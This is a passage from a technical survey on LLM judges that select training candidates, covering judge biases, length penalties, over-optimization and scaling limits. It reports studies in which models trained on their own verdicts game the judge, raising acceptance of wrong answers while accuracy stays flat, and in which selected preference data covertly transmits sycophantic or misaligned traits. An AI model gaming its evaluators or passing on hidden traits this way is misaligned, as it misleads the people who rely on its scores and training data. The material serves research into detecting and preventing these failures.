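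Changing the judge helped more than having the same judge score the candidates repeatedly. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's candidates, the selected answers' accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on maths and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. Judges that are equally good overall can still make different mistakes. On programming, Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same squared bias as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. A panel of judges might therefore cancel some of the bias, though Buvanesh and colleagues tested only one judge at a time.

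### What different judges prefer

Judges differ in both the strength and the direction of their preferences, so a developer can't look up the size of "length bias" or "position bias" and subtract it. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges on sets of 30 answers to factual questions. They built the answers from true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality. To some answers they added elaborate, authoritative-sounding clauses with no content. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for elaboration and for being shown first.

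The table shows seven of the fifteen judges. A positive number means a preference for elaboration or for the first position. The last two columns give the share of the five best answers that the judge's comparisons identified, before and after a correction.

| Judge | Elaboration | First position | Best five found | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | +0.35 | 50% | 82% |
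| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | −2.40 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 93% | 87% |

A coefficient of +1.78 means that, if position had no effect, the judge would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86% of the time. The strongest judges found all five of the best answers without any correction, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred brevity, did worse when a correction was applied. The evidence on the strongest judges is limited, and includes only one set of answers for Claude Opus 4.8. Position had little harmful effect here because the judges compared every pair in both orders.

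A judge's response to length also depends on what makes an answer long. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers, but marked down answers padded with obvious filler. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that all five of the 2026 language models they tested as judges also marked down padding, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

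Lukassen and colleagues changed one irrelevant detail of a comparison at a time and counted how many verdicts changed. Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is sent again, so they subtracted that share. If swapping two answers changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the effect of swapping is 8 percentage points. Besides seven language models, they tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for judging large numbers of candidates.

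Swapping the order of the answers shifted the verdicts of two language models from 2024 by 37 and 21 points, but those of the 2026 models by at most 6. All eight decision models showed a position bias, which was 24 points in one case. Three also tended to favor an answer attributed to a famous model. Fine-tuning a language model into a decision model can add bias. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the verdicts of Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 6 points, and those of two decision models built on it shifted by 26 and 27.

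Style had the strongest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The language models of 2026 reacted to tone about as strongly. Invented citations also made judges less likely to choose an answer. Attaching one to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while attaching one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. Some of these reactions may be sound, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear.

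Most cues mainly changed close verdicts. In most tests, a decision model changed 30% of the verdicts it had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. Tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions and changed even confident verdicts. Best-of-n selection probably involves many close verdicts, because one model writes all the candidates for a prompt.

If a single model writes all the candidates, the judge can't favour one for coming from its own model family. It can still favour candidates that happen to resemble its own writing, and repeated training would strengthen that resemblance. A judge's preference for its own family also matters when a developer compares the trained model with other companies' models. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) measures this preference by checking whether a judge is too confident in its own family's answers, and measures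 position and length biases in the same way.

### Controlling length in Thought Preference Optimization

*Thinking LLMs* explicitly addresses length bias. Without a correction, answers from the baseline trained without thoughts grew by about 15% in one round. The paper gives a figure only for that first round, but growth at the same rate would make answers about 75% longer after four rounds.

The correction puts score and length on the same scale before subtracting one from the other. For each prompt, let $N(s_i)$ be the standardized score of candidate $i$, the same number that GRPO uses as its credit, and let $N(l_i)$ be the length of its answer, standardized in the same way. The corrected score is

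$$s_i' = N(s_i) - \rho\,N(l_i)$$

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty and 0 means no correction. The next table applies this to the four answers to the train question, with length counted in words for simplicity.

| Candidate | Words | $N(s)$ | $N(l)$ | Corrected, ρ = 0.25 | Corrected, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave at 9:05, with ten minutes to spare | 11 | +1.43 | +1.51 | +1.06 | +0.68 |
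| C: leave at 9:15 | 3 | +0.39 | −0.90 | +0.62 | +0.84 |
| B: leave at 9:25 | 3 | −0.65 | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
| D: it depends | 7 | −1.17 | +0.30 | −1.25 | −1.32 |

A still wins at ρ = 0.25, but C wins when ρ is above about 0.43. A's extra words contain useful advice about leaving some slack, but the formula penalizes them just as it would filler.

Standardizing the lengths can make small differences count as much as large ones. If four answers have 100, 101, 102 and 103 words, the longest gets a penalty of 1.34ρ, about the same as if they had 100, 200, 300 and 400. When a prompt's candidates are nearly equal in length, the penalty can therefore decide the winner based on a difference that no reader would notice.

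The researchers usually kept the length penalty ρ between 0 and 0.5. They compared average lengths of chosen and rejected examples and used the smallest ρ at which the chosen ones were not longer. The Self-Taught Evaluator needed a stronger penalty than ArmoRM, whose developers had already removed much of its preference for verbosity. With the penalty, the baseline's answers became slightly shorter in the first round instead of growing.

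But equal length indicates a fair choice only if good answers are no longer than bad ones. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of $r$ across the candidates for a prompt. In the model above, making winners and losers equally long means subtracting $(b + r\sqrt{v_Q})X_i$ from the score. This removes the judge's bias, $bX_i$, but also some real quality, $r\sqrt{v_Q}X_i$.

With the same standard deviations as before and n = 8, the correction raises the winner's gain in quality from 0.95 to 1.01 if $r$ is zero. If $r$ is 0.3, it lowers the gain from 1.02 to 0.94. The correction starts to lower the gain once the correlation exceeds about 0.15, so it can easily do harm when a prompt calls for detail.

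### When data can justify a correction

A developer can't find out how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias by having it compare the same answers more times. Suppose a judge prefers A to a shorter answer C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. A might be better by 1, with length playing no role, or the two might be equally good, with A's length adding 1. Both explanations predict the same 73%, however often the judge repeats the comparison.

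Xu and colleagues prove this for any number of answers. If $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ its length and $c$ the judge's preference for length, the model's predictions depend only on the sum $\theta_i + c x_i$. Replacing $\theta_i$ with $\theta_i + \delta x_i$ and $c$ with $c - \delta$ therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In 48 tests with real judges, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. Calculating a "debiased" score from such data requires an extra assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

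Position bias is easier to measure than length bias because a developer can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. To test for length bias in a similar way, a developer can write the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions are equal in quality, so the judge's choice between them reflects its preference for length. With this design, Xu and colleagues could estimate the preference from the verdicts, and more data made the estimate more precise. The method depends on rewriting an answer without making it better or worse, which is probably harder for an explanation than for a list of facts.

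Another solution is to correct the judge using trusted human labels. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks more attractive, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of cases. A correction fitted to the human labels raised agreement with them from 58% to 86%. Correcting for length without such labels lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43% on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries in which longer ones tend to be better. On Nectar, a set of ranked chat answers, it lowered the share of top answers found from 58% to 52%.

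Xu and colleagues therefore suggest using a few trusted comparisons to decide whether to correct at all. A program applies the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. With ten or more comparisons, the program never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting, but the trials drew on only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. However, even with 40 comparisons, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

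With thousands of labels, a program can learn the correction. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* searches human-labelled comparisons for groups in which the judge's confidence is systematically wrong. If the judge averages 80% confidence in the longer answers in a group, but people prefer them 65% of the time, the method lowers the judge's confidence for similar comparisons. Nobody has to specify in advance which features matter.

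On five datasets, this reduced calibration errors by a median of about 64% for those linked to position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Agreement with human preferences rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Including which answer was longer as an input reduced the remaining length error by about a third. The gains were largest on large datasets, and the correction is less reliable for rare kinds of comparison. The correction also uses human preference as its standard, so if the raters favored long answers, the corrected judge will too. The experiments covered choices between two answers, so they don't show how well the corrected scores would pick the best of many.

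### Preferences that pass through number sequences

Developers can easily measure length and notice when it grows. Some experiments have tested whether selection can also transmit a preference that nobody would notice in the selected texts. They build on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the original experiments, a model told to love an animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those sequences came to prefer the same animal.

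Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, moved the preference from the writer to the judge. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was another copy of the same model, with a prompt that said it loved cats, lions or pandas. The score of a continuation $c$ was

$$\log p(c \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

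The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected. The researchers trained one model on these choices and another on the reversed choices, then asked both to pick a favourite from five animals. The table gives the difference between the two models' preferences for the judge's animal, on the paper's scale. In the second round, each trained model wrote new sequences and the judge selected again.

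| Animal | Winners only, round 1 | Winners only, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

After fine-tuning on the winners alone, the effect grew in the second round for all three animals. DPO produced a much larger effect for cats and lions at first, but that effect shrank in the second round.

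Magistrali and colleagues point out that a preference label contains only one bit of information. Choosing which two candidates form the pair adds more. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five candidates, or about 4.3 bits per prompt, and 56 ways from eight. A larger pool therefore lets a judge pass on more of its preferences, intended or not.

The scoring in this experiment is artificial. Subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything except the animal preference, whereas an ordinary judge's scores depend mostly on other things. When the judge had to name the better of two sequences, the results were weak and inconsistent. With the same prompted judge, the model trained on its choices showed a stronger preference for the target animal than the reversed model did on only 0%, 12% and 34% of the questions for the three animals. If the preference had transferred, these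 figures would have been well above 50%.

### Transfer with an ordinary reward

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) kept the judge's full score and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight lists per prompt, made up of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the model being trained, given a preference for an animal by either a prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, so it still wrote no verdict.

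Such training changes a model in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. Kim and Choi therefore ran each experiment twice from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals, and measured how far the two trained models moved apart. They tested 48 settings, combining two models, two kinds of list, two ways of giving the judge its preference and six pairs of animals. In 18 settings, the trained model's preference shifted towards the judge's animal. Seventeen of these shifts were significant at a 5% false-discovery rate, and one narrowly missed it. They excluded two settings because the models didn't write valid lists, and found no reliable effect in the other 28.

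Another test supports the claim that the scores carried the preference. In two settings, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score in which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared, although the models still changed as much as before. The transfer remained when they replaced the scores with ranks from best to worst in two settings. Best-of-n and DPO pairs also depend only on the order of the scores, so discarding the numbers would not protect against the transfer.

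The judges' preferences affected their scores through surface features. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they differed in the size of numbers they favored. These features are the $X$ in the formula at the start of this section. They affect the trained model's preferences about animals only if that model itself links the feature with the animal. This link was often missing or reversed, which helps explain why the preference did not transfer in many settings.

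The effects were small, with a typical shift changing the relative probability of the two animal names by a factor of about 1.07. The animals named in sampled answers changed measurably in only two settings, and those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting with judges from the other model family or with larger judges of 8 billion parameters. These judges' preferences also affected their scores, but they favoured different lists.

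Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Seven of the twelve settings showed a reliable shift at some point in training, and in four of these the shift appeared in the models' answers. By the end, six settings still had a reliable shift, but two had moved away from the judge's preference. A developer who knows a judge's hidden preference therefore can't be sure which way it will shift the trained model.

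### Selecting real conversations

Preferences may transfer between model families better through ordinary text than through meaningless lists. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 preference pairs from a public dataset. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to calculate how much a prompt such as "You are extremely sycophantic" strengthened its preference for the chosen answer in each pair. They kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores, without changing the chosen and rejected labels.

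DPO training on these pairs made models more sycophantic than training on a random subset did. A different prompt, describing an evil AI, produced a subset that made models more misaligned. The effects also appeared in models unrelated to the one that scored the pairs. This method selects among finished pairs from many prompts and keeps only about one in thirty, whereas best-of-n chooses among candidates for one prompt. Still, the results show that the lack of transfer between model families in Kim and Choi's experiments may not extend to real conversations.

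Hu and colleagues also developed a way to detect such a preference before training. Their program, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that makes the model fit the preference data as well as possible, without changing the model's weights. It first optimizes a list of numbers that takes the place of the prompt, then has the model express those numbers in sentences and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. For the pairs selected for sycophancy, one recovered prompt was an instruction to follow directions and ignore any doubts.

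For almost every model tested, at least one of three searches produced a prompt from which another language model could identify the hidden trait. Searches on randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts. A developer could run the same search on the pairs a judge selected in a round and on a random selection from the same candidates, then compare the results. However, a single prompt can describe only the strongest tendencies in a dataset, and some recovered prompts contained invented details, including a warning about carbohydrates.

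## When more candidates stop improving true quality

In the simple model of the judge's bias, a larger n raises the winner's true quality and its level of the feature the judge favors by the same factor, without limit. With a real judge, the winner's score keeps rising with n, but its true quality may level off or fall. This is called over-optimization.

### Quality at the top of the ranking

Whether quality falls depends on the candidates that get the judge's very highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank all of a model's possible outputs for a prompt by the judge's score. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs that score higher than a share $u$ of the others, the winner of n candidates has the average quality

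$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

If $Q$ never falls, adding candidates never lowers the average quality. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ also has at most one peak, so a developer who raises $n$ step by step can stop when $V$ first declines.

Suppose 20% of the outputs in the bottom 90% of the judge's ranking are correct, 60% of those in the next 9%, and only 10% of those in the top 1%, where a flaw in the judge gives wrong answers high scores. These invented figures give the following results.

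| n | Winner is correct | Winner comes from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 4% |
| 16 | 45.2% | 15% |
| 64 | 36.2% | 47% |
| 256 | 13.8% | 92% |

The best n is 22. Ordinary tests of the judge would probably miss the problem, because only 2% of random pairs include an output from the top 1%. A developer who tried up to 16 candidates would see only improvement. As Gui and colleagues point out, testing with a pool of candidates can't rule out a decline at an n larger than the pool.

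Thought Preference Optimization uses eight candidates, so over-optimization would rarely matter in a single round. But if training imitated the winners perfectly, four rounds would amount to picking the best of 4,096, and nearly every output would resemble the top 1% of the original ranking. A small n therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization when the selection is repeated. The model trained with the Self-Taught Evaluator got worse on Arena-Hard between the second and fourth rounds, which is consistent with over-optimization but doesn't prove it.

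### What a very high score implies

The simple model can't produce such a fall. When quality, bias and noise are all normally distributed, a candidate's expected quality is a straight-line function of its score, with the slope

$$\frac{v_Q}{v_Q+b^2+v_e}$$

A larger bias or more noise makes the line flatter, so quality rises more slowly, but the slope stays positive. Quality can rise and then fall only if the line bends. This could happen if the feature the judge favors does harm only in excess. For example, some detail improves an answer, but too much makes it unreadable.

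The distribution of the judge's errors also matters. Suppose 20% of candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0. The score is the quality plus an independent error. A bad candidate needs an error larger by 1 to get the same score as a good one. The table shows the probability that a candidate with a given score is good under three error distributions, all with a scale of 1.

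| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53% | 89% | over 99.9% | approaches the maximum |
| Laplace | 40% | 40% | 40% | levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 39% | 27% | returns to the average |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good candidate. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times as rare. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so huge errors are almost as common as slightly smaller ones, and a huge score is weak evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that these three outcomes hold in general when quality has an upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) had already proved that selection raises quality without limit when quality is unlimited and the errors are independent with light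 enough tails.

Gui and colleagues simulated selection with up to 512 candidates. Quality rose and then fell in all 24 settings with the heaviest tails. A more accurate judge delayed and reduced the fall but did not prevent it.

### Judges that are less reliable on wrong answers

A judge's errors may also depend on quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct candidates be normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong candidates with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct candidates score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The wrong candidates catch up at roughly

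$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Suppose the means are 1 and 0, and $\sigma_c$ is 1. Then $n^\star$ is about 7 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5, and about 3,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.25. Yet these two judges would score almost the same in a test on random pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate, picking the correct one 71% and 73% of the time. Such a test shows whether two candidates are better than one, but not what happens with hundreds. The formula gives only the order of magnitude of $n^\star$ and does not account for how common correct candidates are.

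Clear declines seem uncommon with real judges and moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. They also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to maths problems. Accuracy never clearly declined when the reward models saw both question and answer.

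One of the four judges, Tulu, failed on the MATH-500 problems when given only the answer, without the question. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by 6 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256. When the question was masked instead of removed, which kept the input in its usual layout, accuracy no longer clearly declined, so the missing information alone doesn't explain the failure.

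### Scaling laws for over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was an early systematic study. Because human raters would have been expensive, the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place to measure true quality and label the judges' training data. As selection by these judges moved the outputs further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the judge, so the researchers could predict them. The relationship between the judge's score and the gold score was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

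DPO can over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of quality and found that they followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Thinking LLMs* corrects the judge's scores instead, so the finding may not apply there, but it is a reason not to treat length control as a general remedy.

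More training data for the judge raises the peak, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold-score gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in $M$ over that range raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Wrong programs that the judge accepts

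*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with a check that the judge never saw. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them itself. Hidden unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected result, measured true quality.

| | 1 candidate | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Selected programs that the judge accepts | about 47% | about 88% |
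| Selected programs that pass the tests | 27% | 29% |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Selection greatly improved the judge's verdicts but hardly improved the programs themselves. Quality levelled off instead of falling, probably because the judge only accepted or rejected each solution, and the final one was chosen at random from those accepted. A judge like this can't favor an extreme candidate over other accepted ones.

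Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this kind of selection. If a share $p$ of the candidates for a problem are correct, and the judge accepts correct ones with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the chance of ending up with a correct candidate is

$$\frac{p\tau}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big), \qquad s = p\tau+(1-p)f$$

For $p$ = 20%, $\tau$ = 90% and $f$ = 30%, this chance is 18% with one candidate and 42% with eight. It never exceeds 43%, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

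In a separate audit of the same kind of programs, the judge in Zhou's experiment accepted about 88% of the correct programs and 45% of the wrong ones. A judge with these acceptance rates might be expected to improve selection by more than two points. It may have been better at distinguishing easy problems from hard ones than at distinguishing correct from wrong solutions to the same problem. Landesberg found this weakness in other judges.

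Larger judges did not solve the problem. On the same programs, the gap with 16 candidates was 0.38 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.11 with a strict prompt, because the judge rejected too much, and 0.72 with a lenient one.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Zhou also trained a model on its own judgments. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, judged them without an answer key, and learned through DPO from pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

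Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and allowing it to return only a final answer and a brief trace in JSON. With normal reasoning, the model got 84% right on a related set of problems. The restriction produced many mistakes that training could exploit, while keeping the kind of task and the judge the same. The results therefore show what can happen when a model often fails, not what usually happens on grade-school maths.

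The original judge's acceptance rate for the model's wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. These answers had a clean structure but wrong arithmetic. They also became shorter on average, so a simple preference for longer answers doesn't explain the change. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy then rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's verdicts caused the false progress, not DPO itself.

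When Gemma-3-12B was both model and judge, the gap widened in three of five training runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

Zhou uses a simple limit on the gap to predict where it can become large. If $a$ is the accuracy, the judge's acceptance rate is at most 1, so

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a \;\le\; 1-a$$

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
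|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, related maths problems, normal reasoning | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The limit follows from arithmetic, so it would hold for any judge. In the experiments, training came close to it when the model was often wrong. The danger depends on how often the model fails rather than on how hard the benchmark is supposed to be. On difficult competition problems, for example, Qwen3-4B with normal reasoning was right 64% of the time, and the gap before any training was only 0.09.

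### Why a panel of judges failed

A panel of judges catches fewer wrong answers when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Zhou used three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and accepted an answer only if all three did. After a model was trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs. In the run with the smallest effect, it accepted 55%, while independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have accepted 47%.

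Using the panel's verdict as the training signal raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a model in which each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. If $q_i(z)$ is the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with plausibility $z$, the panel accepts a wrong answer with probability

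$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(z)\Big] \;\ge\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}[q_i(z)]$$

The right-hand side is the rate for independent judges. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, which raises every judge's acceptance rate at once. Majority voting and averaging have the same weakness. The argument assumes that all judges react to one shared signal, so it doesn't apply if one of them runs the program or checks the answer in some other independent way.

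Asking one judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 80% of the time. It accepts 40% of the wrong answers 75% of the time each, and never accepts the rest. A majority vote over many attempts raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 100% for correct answers and from 30% to 40% for wrong ones. The share falls because the acceptance rate grows by a larger factor for wrong answers. Iyengar found that a panel of real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

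### Making the judge answer first

Telling the Qwen3-4B judge to solve the problem before scoring did not help much, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from the trained model. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and counted the candidate as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could still see the candidate throughout, but it now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Its own answer was correct 97% of the time.

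The judge could evidently find the errors but tended to agree with the answer it was shown. When it solved the problems without seeing the candidate, it accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, so its acceptance rate for wrong candidates can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

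The comparison may exaggerate the effect of having the judge answer first, because the token limit can differ too. In the experiments with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048.

The method requires a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, the judge first wrote a solution of its own.

| Judge | Gap with 16 candidates, ordinary judging | Gap after writing its own solution |
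|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.23 |

Most of the smallest model's own solutions were wrong, so comparing candidates with them made its judgments worse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Zhou also used a judge's verdicts as the training signal, with the judge solving the problem without seeing the candidate. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so there was no false progress, but accuracy didn't improve either. The method also needs answers a program can match, so it would work as poorly as an answer key for the train question.

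### How large n should be in theory

A larger n makes it more likely that the pool contains a good candidate, but also that it contains a badly overrated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* expresses this as a limit on how far the winner's expected quality can fall short of the ideal. Without constants and logarithms, and for quality between 0 and 1, the limit is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

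Here $C$ measures how rare good outputs are. If there is one correct output and the model writes it with probability $p$, $C$ is $1/p$. ε is the judge's typical error on the model's ordinary outputs. The limit is lowest when n is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so if the judge's errors are one-eighth as large, a developer can use about four times as many candidates.

The formula describes the worst case. The paper constructs examples in which quality declines at this rate, but other judges may do much better. The same n can help or harm depending on the judge. With Phi-3-Mini, a small model, and 8,192 candidates per GSM8K problem, selection by the reward model OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while selection by ArmoRM, the main judge in *Thinking LLMs*, raised it by 13.1%.

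Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that average quality is often the wrong measure, because many judges learn from comparisons and many benchmarks report win rates. They prove that when the goal is win rate, the worst-case performance of best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best that any method using the same samples and scores can achieve. The two papers are consistent because a rare output of extreme quality can change the average a lot but has little effect on how often one model beats another.

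Over-optimization remains possible under this measure. Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as probable, so it can make the judge's mistakes up to n times as common. If a judge ranks 1% of the model's output pairs wrongly, the judged win rate of the best of eight can be too high by at most 8 percentage points. If it ranks 20% wrongly, this limit reaches 100 percentage points at n = 5, so it is no longer informative. The limit assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors, so the actual overestimate can be much smaller.

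Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculate the best n exactly for a simplified setting where the model and the judge both use linear regression. More samples always reduce the error if the judge is close enough to the truth, but if it is far enough off, the error is lowest at a finite n. This can happen when worse answers tend to receive more extreme scores, a condition similar to the one Yano and colleagues describe. The pattern also appeared, at least qualitatively, when Mistral-7B judged Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems.

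### A small best n even when samples are free

A wrong answer that passes a check may do more harm than no answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that keep sampling until a solution passes a limited set of unit tests, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They then used a much larger set of tests to determine whether the solution was correct. They gave 1 point for a correct solution, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that had passed the limited tests, and gave 0 points if nothing passed.

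An invented example shows why the best number of attempts can be small. Half of the problems are easy, and each attempt at an easy problem has an 80% chance of a correct solution and a 1% chance of a wrong one that passes. For the hard half, the chances are 1% and 5%. A wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good.

| Attempt | Expected change from easy problems | Expected change from hard problems | Total |
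|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.395 | −0.020 | +0.375 |
| Second | +0.075 | −0.019 | +0.056 |
| Third | +0.014 | −0.018 | −0.003 |

Stopping after two attempts is best, even if more attempts would take no extra compute. By then, almost all the easy problems have a solution, and more attempts at the hard ones mostly produce wrong solutions that pass.

In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It was sometimes zero when the model was weak and errors were heavily penalized. Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed the check, so some of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

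The same problem affects training data. Rao and colleagues found that solutions that took many attempts to obtain were more often wrong. A developer can therefore do better by dropping a prompt than by sampling until a candidate passes.

### Finding the limit from data

The theoretical formulas depend on quantities that a developer rarely knows, such as the judge's typical error, so developers usually have to measure the best n. Gui and colleagues take prompts with known correct answers and split them in half. On one half, they check whether the judge's top-scoring answers are worse than average and, if so, choose a limit on n. They then test on the other half whether the limit helps. Their check was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help.

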